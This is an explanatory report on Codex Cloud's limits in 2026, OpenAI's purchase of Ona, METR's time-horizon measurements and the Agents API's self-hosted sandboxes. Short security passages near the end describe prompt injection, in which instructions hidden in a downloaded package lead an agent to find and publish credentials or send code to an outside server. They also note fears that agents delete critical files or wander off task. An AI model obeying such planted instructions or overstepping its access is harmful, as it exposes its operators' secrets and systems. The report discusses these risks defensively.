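Forum posts suggest that the proxy interfered with testing. In *Testcontainers Cloud cannot connect from Codex Cloud*, a developer had turned on internet access and tried to run tests against temporary databases and services on another company's machines. Codex Cloud could reserve one of those machines but could not connect to it over SSH or WebSocket, a method for keeping a web connection open. The developer suspected the proxy. In *Codex internet access not working*, tests could not reach a stock-trading service. Another user replied that the program had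 to be set to use the proxy explicitly, so this case looks more like missing instructions than a true block. A complaint from October 2025, *Codex with ‘unrestricted internet access’ are still hard-blocked by an internal allowlist*, describes Codex refusing custom addresses even with every restriction off. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the problems before spring 2026.

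Many projects had a reasonable workaround. The setup script could create a small database inside the container and fill it with invented records for the agent to test against offline. This was often good practice anyway, since it kept real customer data away from the agent.

### Limits for companies and long jobs

A company could choose the packages, the network rules and who had access, but it could not move a Codex Cloud container into its own cloud account. In May 2026, OpenAI supported healthcare organizations' use of Codex in compliance with HIPAA, the American law on health data, only when Codex ran in local environments.

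Codex's cloud service also required repositories to be hosted in GitHub's own cloud, according to OpenAI's *Admin Setup* as it stood in early May 2026. Companies that kept code on their own servers or on GitLab could use OpenAI's software kit to build something similar on their own infrastructure. The GitHub cloud requirement was loosening just before the Ona announcement. *Codex CLI Enterprise Deployment* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a connector for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that companies host themselves. The connector gave Codex access to more code but did not by itself move the container that ran the code.

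It is less clear how long a task could run. The 1 to 30 minutes given at launch was a typical time, not a cap. By September 2025 OpenAI had seen GPT-5-Codex work alone for more than seven hours in testing, but it did not say that Codex Cloud customers could run tasks that long. OpenAI's guides to administration, security and internet access from May 2026 give no maximum, which would have made a two-day job hard for a company to plan. In the forum post *Codex Cloud*, a user whose job had stopped because of "resource limits" could not tell whether the limit was on memory, processor time, disk space or running time, and asked how to get more.

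Setup scripts had a separate time limit. In 2025, users reported in *Codex Changelog Indicates Setup Script Timeout is Now 10 Minutes* that Codex was stopping their scripts after five minutes, although OpenAI had announced a limit of ten. A reply acknowledged the fault. The Elixir developer's setup took 13 minutes or longer, which suggests that OpenAI later raised the limit, at least for some users.

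OpenAI sold Codex as part of its ChatGPT subscriptions, with usage limits that varied by plan. In September 2025 it said that the Plus, Edu and Business plans covered a few focused coding sessions a week, while the more expensive Pro plan could support a full working week. Business customers could buy credits for more use, and Enterprise customers drew on a shared pool. In February 2026 OpenAI temporarily doubled the usage limits on its paid plans.

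As of May 2026, according to Vaughan, a script could start a cloud task from the terminal but could not create or change the configuration that the task used. Someone had to do that by hand on the Codex settings page, which was a nuisance for a company with hundreds of repositories.

OpenAI's *Deploying Codex in Higher Education* (2026), written for universities in April, recommends Codex Cloud for background repository work that ends in a reviewable change. But it advises administrators to start with the desktop app and turn on cloud work later, once people have learned to check the agent's output.

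### A two-day migration

Suppose that in early May 2026 a bank wants to move its internal login service to a new web framework. The service has 600 files, and the engineer in charge expects an agent to need about two days. The tests check logins against a user database inside the bank's network.

If the bank keeps the code on its own GitHub server, the job cannot start, because Codex Cloud does not yet accept such repositories, according to OpenAI's guide. If the code is in GitHub's cloud, the setup script still has to download the bank's private packages, which the service uses. It can log in to the bank's package server with a secret and download them if the server accepts connections from the internet, but setup fails if the server is reachable only from inside the bank.

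Suppose the packages install and the agent converts the first 50 files. The tests that need no database pass, but the login tests all fail because the container cannot reach the user database. The engineer could ask the security team to open the database to the internet and put its password in an ordinary variable. A bank would almost certainly refuse, so the migration could not continue as planned.

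The engineer can get part of it working by having the setup script build a database of invented users, so that the login tests pass. But some of the bank's oldest accounts might store their passwords in a format that the new framework cannot read. None of the invented accounts use that format, so the agent cannot discover the problem. Someone at the bank would have to find it later by running the new code against a realistic copy of the database, and then start another task to fix it.

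The length of the job causes more trouble. OpenAI doesn't promise a two-day session, so the engineer divides the work into 30 tasks and preserves the code between them by having each task add its changes to a shared migration branch. If nobody starts a task overnight, the saved container may expire, but then the next task only has to repeat the setup. It is a more serious problem if the old and new frameworks cannot run together, because the service will not start until most of the files have been converted, and nobody can properly test the code from the early tasks. Midway through, the agent may also find that it needs another private package. It has no credential to download one, so the engineer has to add the package to the setup and start a new task.

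Remote SSH arrived in the middle of that month. With it, the engineer could run the whole migration on a machine inside the bank that could reach the database and keep its files overnight. But the bank would have to build the machine, isolate it from other systems, limit its credentials and delete it when the migration was done. Ona's runner already automated much of that work.

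## The June 2026 agreement and the reasons for it

OpenAI and Ona announced the sale on 11 June 2026. OpenAI would acquire Ona's technology for running agents in secure cloud environments and take on its staff. *OpenAI buys Ona to help rein in AI agents* (2026), an InfoWorld article, put their number at 79. After the deal closed, they were to work with the Codex team on persistent environments for companies and help bring Codex to more large customers.

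The sale was subject to customary closing conditions, and neither company named the regulators that had to approve it. Until the closing, Ona would keep serving customers under its existing commitments. Both companies said they would remain separate before the closing. Neither said this about the period afterward, although Bowden (2026) wrote in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Agent Cloud Platform Ona* that they would remain separate after the transaction.

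Neither company disclosed the price. The most detailed public guess came from Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, who spoke to InfoWorld. IDC put Ona's 2025 revenue at roughly $7 million. Dayaratna supposed that revenue might reach $15 million in 2026, which he called generous, and multiplied that figure by 30 to get "$450 million or $500 million or so." His more cautious revenue guesses of $10 million to $12 million would give $300 million to $360 million. The multiple is the weakest part of the estimate, since OpenAI may have valued the team and technology without much regard to revenue. eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Ona to Make Codex Safer for Enterprise Developers* called the acquisition apparently small. Even $500 million would have been about 0.06% of OpenAI's recent $852 billion valuation.

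IDC's revenue figure is hard to reconcile with Ona's statement in September 2025 that it had signed a contract worth nearly $10 million. They can both be right if the contract runs for several years.

A stock-market prospectus might eventually reveal the price. OpenAI had filed one confidentially by June but later ruled out a 2026 listing, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By 1 December it expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). No official price appears to have been published by then, and OpenAI may never disclose a purchase of this size separately.

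### The case each company made

One of OpenAI's reasons for the acquisition is that the most valuable things people do with Codex now take "hours or days, rather than minutes." If so, people need a persistent environment so they can hand over a job, leave the machine where they started it, and check progress or make decisions from another device.

OpenAI said organizations need more than a capable model when they move from trying agents to relying on them. It listed five things they want to control: where agents run, which systems they can reach, what their credentials allow, how their activity is logged and how their work is reviewed. Under OpenAI's plan, Ona's environments would run in the customer's own cloud, and OpenAI would supply the model and the orchestration. Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's core products lead, said the purchase would make Codex easier to deploy securely.

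These claims do not depend on each other. OpenAI could have run long jobs in persistent environments on its own machines, and a bank's security team might be satisfied with a disposable environment inside the bank's network. Buying Ona in particular makes most sense if many valuable jobs need an environment that is both persistent and inside the customer's network, as the bank's migration did.

Johannes Landgraf, Ona's chief executive, wrote that three months earlier he had not been thinking about selling. He said that conversations with "Sam, Tibo, and the Codex team" changed that, presumably meaning Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Sottiaux.

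One reason for the agreement was what the companies could offer customers together. Ona had the environments, while OpenAI had the models, a more polished product, and research and distribution on a scale that Ona "could never reach alone." Landgraf argued that big companies seem slow to adopt AI because a wrong change can expose customer data or break a service that people depend on. He thought they could move faster if they had more confidence in the result.

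His other reason was that he shared OpenAI's aims. He wanted AI to give every person and organization more agency, "not just a small elite," and he praised OpenAI for choosing "a culture of empowerment and opportunity over fear and obligation." The last phrase may be a criticism of Anthropic, which he did not name.

Only the commercial reason can be checked, and IDC's estimate gives it some support. Revenue of $7 million across 79 employees is less than $90,000 each, which would barely cover an engineer's salary in many places. Ona was probably still spending its investors' money, so a partner with millions of users would have been attractive even to a founder who loved running his own company. Landgraf mentioned neither revenue nor the price in his post.

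### How fast Codex was growing

OpenAI said that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, "up 400% from earlier this year." That is a fivefold increase, from about 1 million.

OpenAI did not date that starting point. The Decoder's *OpenAI buys Ona to push Codex toward long running autonomous coding tasks* put it at the beginning of the year, but another OpenAI figure makes this doubtful. The news site Quartz reported that weekly users had grown more than sixfold since the desktop app came out in early February, which implies roughly 800,000 users at that point. If Codex had started the year with 1 million, it would have had to lose users in January. OpenAI more likely measured the 400% from a week in February or March, when the app had already attracted new users, or rounded the number down.

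Quartz gives 3 million weekly users for April, and eWeek gives 4 million for mid-May. Codex gained about 2 million users in the two months or so before the announcement, half of its growth since the 1 million mark. Growth was slowing in percentage terms, since the count tripled between the 1 million mark and April, then rose by about two-thirds between April and June.

About a million users, roughly one in five, were knowledge workers rather than developers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast. OpenAI had been adding plugins for salespeople, investment bankers and stock analysts. This explains why it spoke of "software and knowledge work" when it announced the purchase of Ona, whose product had been built for programmers.

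OpenAI had a large audience for what Ona sold, but the number of users is a poor measure of demand for long-running agents. It includes both someone who asks one question about a spreadsheet and a team that runs ten agents all week. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown by task length or say how many users worked in the cloud.

### How long agents can work

The best outside evidence on how agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

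METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β is a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

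A company would normally want better odds than that. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and β is set to 1 for simplicity, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 10 hours, and a 95% chance on tasks of about two hours. The same agent can therefore seem ready for a week's work or only about two hours of work, depending on how much failure the customer will accept.

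Success also varies by task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes attempted tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed job would have helped only with the mixed group.

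METR had trouble measuring the strongest models even before OpenAI announced the purchase. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few long tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released earlier that year, ran from 5 to 66 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe METR's 20 November update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the horizon was 40 hours on the day of the update, counting back at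 that rate gives about 14 hours on 11 June. The true June figure could be well above or below that, because models do not arrive on a smooth schedule and the set of tasks changed in between.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a problem with treating every doubling as an equal step. He reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's assumption held up fairly well outside that range. His correction makes some earlier progress look less impressive, but it matters less for the jobs OpenAI had in mind, which take longer than half an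 hour.

#### Human time and running time

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can keep running. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can write working code in one go and need to look up less. If an agent works four times as fast as a person, a 14-hour task takes it three and a half hours and a 40-hour task takes ten. On these assumptions, the benchmark supports OpenAI's June 2026 talk of hours more than the idea that one difficult task would keep an agent busy for days.

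Jobs can also last for days because of their volume. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could share them. If the 600 files in the bank's migration can be converted independently, the job is long but no harder than its hardest file. But if nothing runs until most of the files have changed, and each repair reveals another fault, the job is also long in METR's sense.

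An agent may also spend time waiting for a slow build to finish, or wait overnight for someone to approve a change. OpenAI's announcement describes people checking progress, giving direction and reviewing results, so the company did not expect agents to work for days without help. A job that stops for review needs a persistent environment as much as one that runs continuously.

#### Success on real work

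METR's tasks are cleaner than most office work. They come with full instructions and an automatic check of the answer, and the people whose times are used for comparison had no previous knowledge of the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

The November update included work that depends more on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

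OpenAI's own figures show a similar gap between tests and daily work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks from its staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate was 46% in October, up from 23% in March. At nearly the same success rate, METR's horizon for the best models was around a work week, more than ten times as long.

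The two measurements differ partly because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and probably kept some of the easiest and hardest for themselves. Their tasks also relied on knowledge of OpenAI's systems that an agent might not have. Still, OpenAI's measurement is probably closer to what a company would experience with its own code. If the rate rose steadily between March and October, OpenAI's agents were finishing between a quarter and a half of such tasks alone when it agreed to buy Ona.

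OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring mostly means watching numbers and reacting when something goes wrong. It suits an agent in a persistent environment because it can continue for days and requires little difficult reasoning. OpenAI also reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Such heavy use suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, though they do not pay for them themselves.

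Errors add up over a long job. Suppose the bank's migration consists of 30 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance of getting all 30 right is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21%. The odds are far better if the agent can catch most of its mistakes by running tests, or if an engineer reviews each step.

The two parts of OpenAI's argument support each other more than its announcement makes clear. Long tasks are most promising where an agent can check its own work, which inside a company often means running tests against a private database or an internal service. An agent can run those tests from an environment in the company's network. If the agent had run the bank's migration in OpenAI's own cloud, the migration would have passed every test on invented accounts and still failed for some of the bank's oldest customers.

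### What companies want before they deploy agents

The evidence that companies insist on controlling the environment is weaker. Much of it comes from Ona, OpenAI and industry analysts, and the analysts who commented on the deal gave opinions rather than survey results. IDC, Gartner, Moor Insights & Strategy and Info-Tech Research Group sell research and advice, not coding agents, but technology vendors are often clients of such firms.

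They mostly agreed with OpenAI. Dayaratna said OpenAI lacked a secure place where companies could run agents that kept their memory. Gartner wrote that Ona would give Codex "the essential scaling capability it lacked." Jason Andersen of Moor said large companies did most of the meaningful spending on software development and wanted more governance and security than Codex or Claude Code could provide. Jeremy Roberts of Info-Tech called Ona boring but "absolutely necessary." He thought IT departments would value being able to run Codex in a private cloud with their own rules for logs and credentials.

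Dayaratna was less certain about the product. He said he would expect OpenAI to need this kind of technology, but said of Ona's version, "I don't know how good it is, to be honest."

According to InfoWorld, technology and security chiefs worry more specifically that an agent might delete critical files, wander off task and run up a huge bill overnight, or be tricked by an attacker. Moving the environment into the customer's cloud addresses some of these risks better than others. An isolated machine limits which files an agent can delete, wherever the machine is. A scoped credential reduces what an attacker can gain by tricking the agent. Neither limits spending on model use, which requires a cap in the harness or the customer's account. An agent with too much access may even be more dangerous inside a company's network than outside it, because it can reach systems that have no public address.

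Only one of the five kinds of control OpenAI listed, control over where agents run, clearly calls for something like Ona's runner. A provider can restrict access, scope credentials, record activity and require review on machines it manages, and Codex Cloud already did some of this. But companies with strict rules about where their code may go, or with services that only internal machines can reach, need agents' environments to be in their own network. Banks and drug companies, the customers Ona emphasized, often have both.

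The closest thing to a case study is the 13-fold growth in Ona's weekly agent sessions. But Ona ran environments both in its own cloud and in its customers' clouds, and Landgraf did not give separate figures for the two. Some customers may have wanted the agents or the ready-made workspaces and cared less about where they ran. For example, one customer he quoted liked being able to start investigating a security breach from a phone during a meeting, which any cloud agent with the right access could allow.

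IDC's estimate that Ona took in only about $7 million in 2025 suggests that demand was still modest, even though the company, formerly Gitpod, had offered workspaces in customers' own clouds for years. Companies might have wanted this kind of control but had few agents useful enough to need it. Ona changed its name and turned to agents only in September 2025, so most of that year's revenue probably came from its older business. The rapid growth in sessions in 2026 fits the idea that demand rose once the agents improved, although it does not show that sales grew as well.

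OpenAI's wording does not resolve this uncertainty. It said organizations "should be able to" use persistent agents with confidence, but it did not say they were refusing to use any others. Many of Codex's 5 million weekly users must have had employers that tolerated it without a customer-controlled environment. But for a company like the bank, not having that environment could rule out a whole class of work.

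### Why OpenAI bought Ona instead of building its own

OpenAI has not publicly explained why it chose to buy Ona. It already had some of the components, including a harness that could send commands to another machine, a cloud service that prepared containers and, since May, a way to connect to a company's machines over SSH. But it had no product that customers could install in their own cloud accounts to create, limit and delete environments automatically.

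Building one would have taken time. Gitpod needed about ten months to write and release its replacement for Kubernetes, with engineers who had spent years learning how workspaces fail. OpenAI could assign more people, and coding agents had made programming much faster by 2026, so saving engineering time was a weaker reason to buy than it would have been in 2024. But a company cannot speed up a bank's security review in the same way. Ona's software had already passed whatever reviews its customers required, and OpenAI said the two companies shared several customers.

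OpenAI could have spent less by letting customers connect their own sandboxes to Codex, as Anthropic had begun doing in May 2026 with Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. Customers would then have to set up the machines, isolate them and supply the credentials. Large technology companies may prefer that arrangement because they already have tools for this work. Customers with fewer specialists would get more from Ona, which had automated much of it.

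Gartner thought OpenAI was responding to Anthropic's move. The dates make that possible but not obvious. Landgraf wrote in June that he had not been thinking of a sale three months before, so talks could have begun any time from about mid-March. If they began in March or April, Anthropic's release could have hurried the deal but did not cause it. If they began in May, the companies would have had only a few weeks to negotiate.

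Andersen suggested a longer-term motive. Software and cloud companies were building their own tools around the popular models, and he thought OpenAI and Anthropic could become "just another model that could be easily replaced" unless they offered companies more. Owning the environment as well as the agent would give OpenAI something to sell besides access to a model. This is an analyst's interpretation, and OpenAI did not give this reason itself.

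#### Astral and Promptfoo

In March 2026, OpenAI had made two other purchases related to coding or to companies' use of agents. One was Astral, according to gentic.news. Astral makes uv, which installs Python packages, and Ruff, which checks Python code for errors and bad style. For a coding agent, uv's speed shortens the setup of its environment, and Ruff's quick checks let the agent correct mistakes before it runs a long series of tests.

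The other was Promptfoo, a startup whose product helps large businesses find and fix security problems in AI models during development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to put Promptfoo's technology into Frontier rather than Codex. Frontier is a platform on which organizations build and manage agents. OpenAI did not disclose the price of this acquisition either. A company could use Promptfoo's tests to find out whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a document, and Ona's controls to limit the damage if the tests miss a case.

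OpenAI probably had different reasons for buying Astral and Ona. Astral's tools uv and Ruff are open source, so OpenAI could already use them for free. Buying Astral gave it their maintainers and a say in what they built next. With Ona, it also acquired a commercial service that banks and drug companies were using for their own software, and that someone would have to keep running after the sale.

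## The August closing, Ona's customers and the Agents API

OpenAI completed the purchase on 10 August 2026, sixty days after announcing it. Ona reported the closing in a single line added to the top of Landgraf's June post, and its website is now labeled "Part of OpenAI."

The deal needed regulatory approval, so its closing implies that the companies obtained it. A review in Germany or the United States is plausible because Gitpod GmbH is German and OpenAI is American, but the companies do not appear to have said which authorities reviewed the deal or whether any set conditions.

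The companies have not disclosed the price either. They also do not appear to have said how many of Ona's 79 employees stayed, or what jobs Landgraf and the other founders now hold. New versions of Ona's own software kept appearing through November, so someone still maintains it.

### What happened to Ona's product

Ona's customers felt the effects of the sale before it closed. In a notice that summer, Ona told them that Anthropic intended to end Ona's access to Claude models "sometime this week" and had linked the decision to OpenAI's planned purchase. Ona immediately withdrew its Claude-based agent from Ona Cloud, the version of its service that ran on machines Ona managed. It also moved customers' automations to the closest OpenAI model and told customers they did not have to do anything.

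That may have been optimistic. A team that has spent weeks adjusting its instructions until Claude handles a nightly job properly cannot assume a GPT model will follow them the same way. Nobody watches an automation as it runs, so the team might not notice a change in quality until someone reviews the pull requests.

Enterprise customers who paid Anthropic through their own accounts could keep using Claude with Ona's agent. Anthropic had not asked Ona to end this access, but Ona was not confident that it would last and strongly advised these customers to move to the Codex harness.

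Both companies could have foreseen this. Anthropic had already withdrawn Claude from the coding tool Windsurf after news emerged that OpenAI was in talks to buy it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

In its notice, Ona argued that the best tools should win on quality and value, not because "competitors are locked out." Eighteen days after the closing, OpenAI took a similar step against a rival, announcing in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff and said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI gave about eleven weeks' notice, the most its contract provided, while Ona had only a few days. In both cases, a change of owner reduced customers'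 choice of models.

Ona later shut down Ona Cloud altogether, which ended the service for people on the Free and Core plans because they could use only the machines Ona hosted in Frankfurt and Virginia. At the prices Ona (2025) published when it took its new name, an individual programmer could rent an environment with four virtual processors for 23 cents an hour. Ona mentions the shutdown on a page about usage, where it directs former customers to their old invoices but gives no date or reason. The shutdown must have come after the Anthropic notice, which still included arrangements for Ona Cloud users.

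Companies can still run Ona in their own cloud accounts, and Ona still offers this option to new customers through its sales team. Ona's *AWS runner* (2026) lists ten releases between the announcement and the closing, about one every six days, and ten more from then until 20 November, about one every ten days. The pace may have slowed because engineers moved to other Codex work, but a count of releases is a crude measure, and the November releases were mostly security patches and bug fixes.

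Ona also kept adding features. Administrators can now have Ona stop an environment that has passed its maximum age, even while an agent is working in it. Users can queue new instructions while Codex is busy, and an automation can prompt for details, such as a ticket number, before it starts.

Ona's agent now runs on OpenAI's models. As of November, Ona normally required customers to connect the agent to OpenAI, either directly or through Amazon. Customers who had already connected Anthropic or Google can still edit those settings, but new connections are limited to OpenAI and Amazon. Ona's *AWS Bedrock (OpenAI API)* describes the older Amazon connection for Claude models as deprecated, meaning Ona discourages its use and may remove it.

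In its summer notice, Ona promised that its commitment to choice would not change. Customers can presumably still install Claude Code in its environments and sign in with their own Anthropic accounts. But Ona now tells new users to start with Codex Agent, its name for the Codex harness running in an Ona environment.

### The Agents API

On 10 September, a month after the closing, OpenAI released the Agents API, which lets developers build their own cloud agents on the Codex harness. OpenAI runs the harness, and the developer's application sends it tasks and receives the results. That month, OpenAI also released the new Codex Cloud, a separate service for people who use Codex through a ChatGPT subscription.

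In April, two months before the Ona announcement, OpenAI had already introduced a similar product, a software kit for agents that work in sandboxes (*The next evolution of the Agents SDK*, 2026). With that kit, OpenAI explains, the developer's own application runs the harness. With the Agents API, OpenAI also stores the record of each session, shortens it when it grows too long and lets the developer resume the session later.

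The service can also divide a job among subagents, which are additional agents with their own context windows. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a half-hour spike in server errors. The agent has up to three subagents at a time analyze recent deployments, error messages and dependencies, and it saves its findings in a file.

The Agents API is in public beta, so OpenAI may still change it. Developers pay for the models, tools and hosted machines they use, but nothing extra for the harness. Ciridae, an early customer, reported that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and its agents responded four times as fast. OpenAI chose Ciridae's quotation for its announcement and did not explain there what the evaluation measured.

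Some agents need no execution environment. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that only answers questions or looks things up in outside services. If an agent needs to run commands or edit files, the developer can use a sandbox that OpenAI hosts or connect a self-hosted one.

### Sandboxes that OpenAI hosts

For a hosted sandbox, the developer lists the packages and files the agent needs. OpenAI prepares a Linux machine with them, then runs any setup commands the developer supplied. If a command fails, the agent does not start.

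The machines come in three sizes, ranging from one virtual processor with 1 gigabyte of memory to four processors with 16 gigabytes. That is enough for analyzing a spreadsheet or repairing auth.ts, but it might not be enough for a large company's main program. Ona Cloud had offered machines with up to 32 processors and 128 gigabytes.

Hosted sandboxes have internet access by default, whereas in the spring Codex Cloud normally disconnected its containers before the agent began work. A developer who accepts the new default therefore has less protection against an agent that follows malicious instructions and sends code to an outside server. The developer can turn access off or restrict it to up to 100 named sites. Each name has to be exact, so a download fails if an approved site redirects it to an unlisted one.

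Code that the agent writes can read ordinary environment variables, but developers can put passwords and other secrets in a vault, which keeps the real values outside the sandbox.

Files remain in a hosted sandbox between requests, so an agent can stop for a person's answer and continue where it left off. OpenAI keeps the sandbox alive by sending it regular signals. If both the signals and the agent's activity stop for an hour, OpenAI may delete the sandbox, and the developer cannot change that limit. Files the agent saved in a designated output folder by the end of a request remain available for download. A half-converted program elsewhere on the disk would be lost with the sandbox, so a developer planning a two-day migration should have the agent save its work to a repository as it goes.

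### Connecting a customer's own machine

A hosted sandbox cannot reach the user database inside the bank's private network. The bank would need to supply its own sandbox and connect it in the way OpenAI describes. Suppose the bank has built an internal programming assistant on the Agents API, and an engineer asks it to fix the login tests in auth.ts:

1. The bank's application asks the API to create a session. It names the model, gives the agent its instructions and specifies that the bank will supply the environment.
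2. The API returns a session record, which includes an ID for the environment and an address to connect to.
3. The application starts a virtual machine inside the bank's network, with the code and packages already on it. It passes the ID, the address and a key to that machine.
4. A small program called the executor starts on the machine. It registers with OpenAI using the ID and the key, then opens a connection to the address.
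5. The application sends the engineer's request. The agent begins once it has both a request and a connected machine.
6. The harness, on OpenAI's servers, queries the model, which outputs a call to run "npm test". The harness sends this command over the connection. The executor runs it, the tests query the user database, and the executor sends the output back.
7. The harness repeats this until the agent has finished. The application collects the result, and the bank can keep the machine for the next request or shut it down.

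The executor always opens the connection from inside the bank. Corporate firewalls generally block incoming connections but allow approved outgoing ones, so the bank only has to permit outgoing traffic to two OpenAI addresses. Neither the virtual machine nor the database needs a public address. This setup removes the network obstacle that would have stopped the bank's migration in Codex Cloud that spring.

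The harness and the executor communicate directly, so the application does not have to relay each command. It can follow the agent's progress as it happens or wait for OpenAI to notify it that the job is done. In either case, test output and the contents of files the agent reads go to OpenAI.

#### Why there are two keys

The application's key stays outside the sandbox, which gets an environment key that can only connect environments. The application's key is used to start sessions and pay for the model. It also gives access to read sessions and, if the bank uses OpenAI's vault, may allow managing the vault.

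The bank has to assume that the agent, or code the agent has downloaded, can read anything on the virtual machine. For example, a malicious instruction hidden in a package could make the agent search the machine for keys and publish them. If the application's key were among them, the attacker could start sessions at the bank's expense and read the records of other people's work. The environment key does not permit either.

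The executor registers with an environment key and an environment ID, both of which are on the machine. An attacker who stole both might still, in principle, connect a different computer to the session and return false results to the harness. OpenAI tells customers to keep the key out of source code, machine images and logs, and to replace or revoke it when needed. The key must belong to the same project, and the same user or service account, as the session.

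#### When the connection drops

The executor reconnects automatically after a brief interruption, but the command it was running may fail. For example, a 20-minute build can fail if the connection drops partway through, and the harness does not restart it. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, the agent may still complete its turn, so the bank's application should check the results of individual commands rather than rely on the agent having finished.

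A new request may also arrive when no machine is connected. The API then waits up to five minutes for an executor to connect. If none does, the request fails, and connecting a machine later does not restart it. Five minutes is plenty for starting a prepared virtual machine, but might not be enough for one that has to install everything first. The Elixir project with the 13-minute setup would miss the deadline unless its developer saved a prepared machine image.

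Losing the machine itself is more serious. If it fails after the agent has converted 300 of the migration's 600 files, OpenAI still has the session record. The bank can start a replacement and connect it under the same ID, but it will not contain the converted files. The bank has to restore them from its own storage, a snapshot or a repository.

OpenAI warns that a message reporting an idle session does not mean it is safe to stop the virtual machine, because a request may be about to start. Deleting a session does not stop its machine, so an application that deleted thousands of finished sessions without also stopping their machines could leave the bank paying for all of them.

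### Who supplies the machines

Many customers will rent sandboxes from a specialist. At launch OpenAI named nine partners, including Cloudflare, Oracle, Modal and E2B. Its guide now has instructions for ten providers. Amazon and Databricks have joined the list, and Runloop is no longer on it. Ona is on neither list.

The partners offer different combinations of processors, graphics chips, storage and startup speed. Some can place the sandbox inside the customer's private cloud network, as Ona's runner does.

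E2B's *OpenAI Agents API* describes two ways for a customer to control a rented sandbox. The customer's application can start and stop it directly, or OpenAI can send an automatic message, called a webhook, when a session needs a machine, and a separate controller program creates one. The controller keeps the provider's software out of the main application, but it has to verify that each message is genuine, check that the session still needs a machine and avoid creating two for the same session. E2B advises developers to try the direct method first.

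### Codex through Amazon Bedrock

A company can also use Codex without sending its requests to OpenAI's servers, by going through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock offers AI models from several companies, including some of OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Configure Codex with Amazon Bedrock* explains how to connect the terminal program, desktop app or VS Code extension to Bedrock. The harness runs on the user's machine and calls the model through the company's Amazon account.

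This setup is for local use of Codex. It does not by itself create a cloud machine, keep a job running after a laptop goes to sleep or let someone check on the job from a phone. Ona's Enterprise product can provide these functions. Its runner creates the environment in the customer's Amazon account, the Codex harness runs there, and the model runs on Bedrock. As of November, the fast mode for GPT-6.1 Sol and the highest reasoning setting were unavailable through Bedrock.

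Ona already supported OpenAI models through Amazon in June, before the sale closed. Its release notes for 25 June describe improvements to that connection.

### How the Agents API compares with the June plan

In June OpenAI promised agents that would keep working "inside a customer's cloud environment even when laptops are closed." A self-hosted sandbox makes this possible. The bank can keep the machine running in its own network for days and control what it can access. As OpenAI had planned, it supplies the model and runs the harness.

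But OpenAI had also said that Ona's technology would provide the environments, and customers of the Agents API have to find their own. A bank, for example, has to write software to do much of what Ona's runner automates, or buy it from a provider. The self-hosted option is therefore closer to Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents than to the product OpenAI bought.

The Agents API also gives customers less control over their data than the June announcement might have led them to expect. At present, the United States is the only region to which OpenAI can confine the service's data. The API does not support Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's arrangement for customers who do not want it to store their requests and results. Both restrictions apply even if the customer supplies the sandbox. They alone might make the service unusable for sensitive code at a European drug company or an Asian sovereign wealth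 fund, the sort of customer Landgraf had boasted of.

OpenAI does not credit Ona's code or staff in its launch announcement or its guides to the Agents API. The only evidence for a connection is timing and resemblance, and neither is strong. The companies had said they would stay separate until the closing, which left Ona's engineers 31 days to contribute before the launch, while Flex had taken about ten months. They could have advised on the design or fixed problems, but they are unlikely to have built much of the service.

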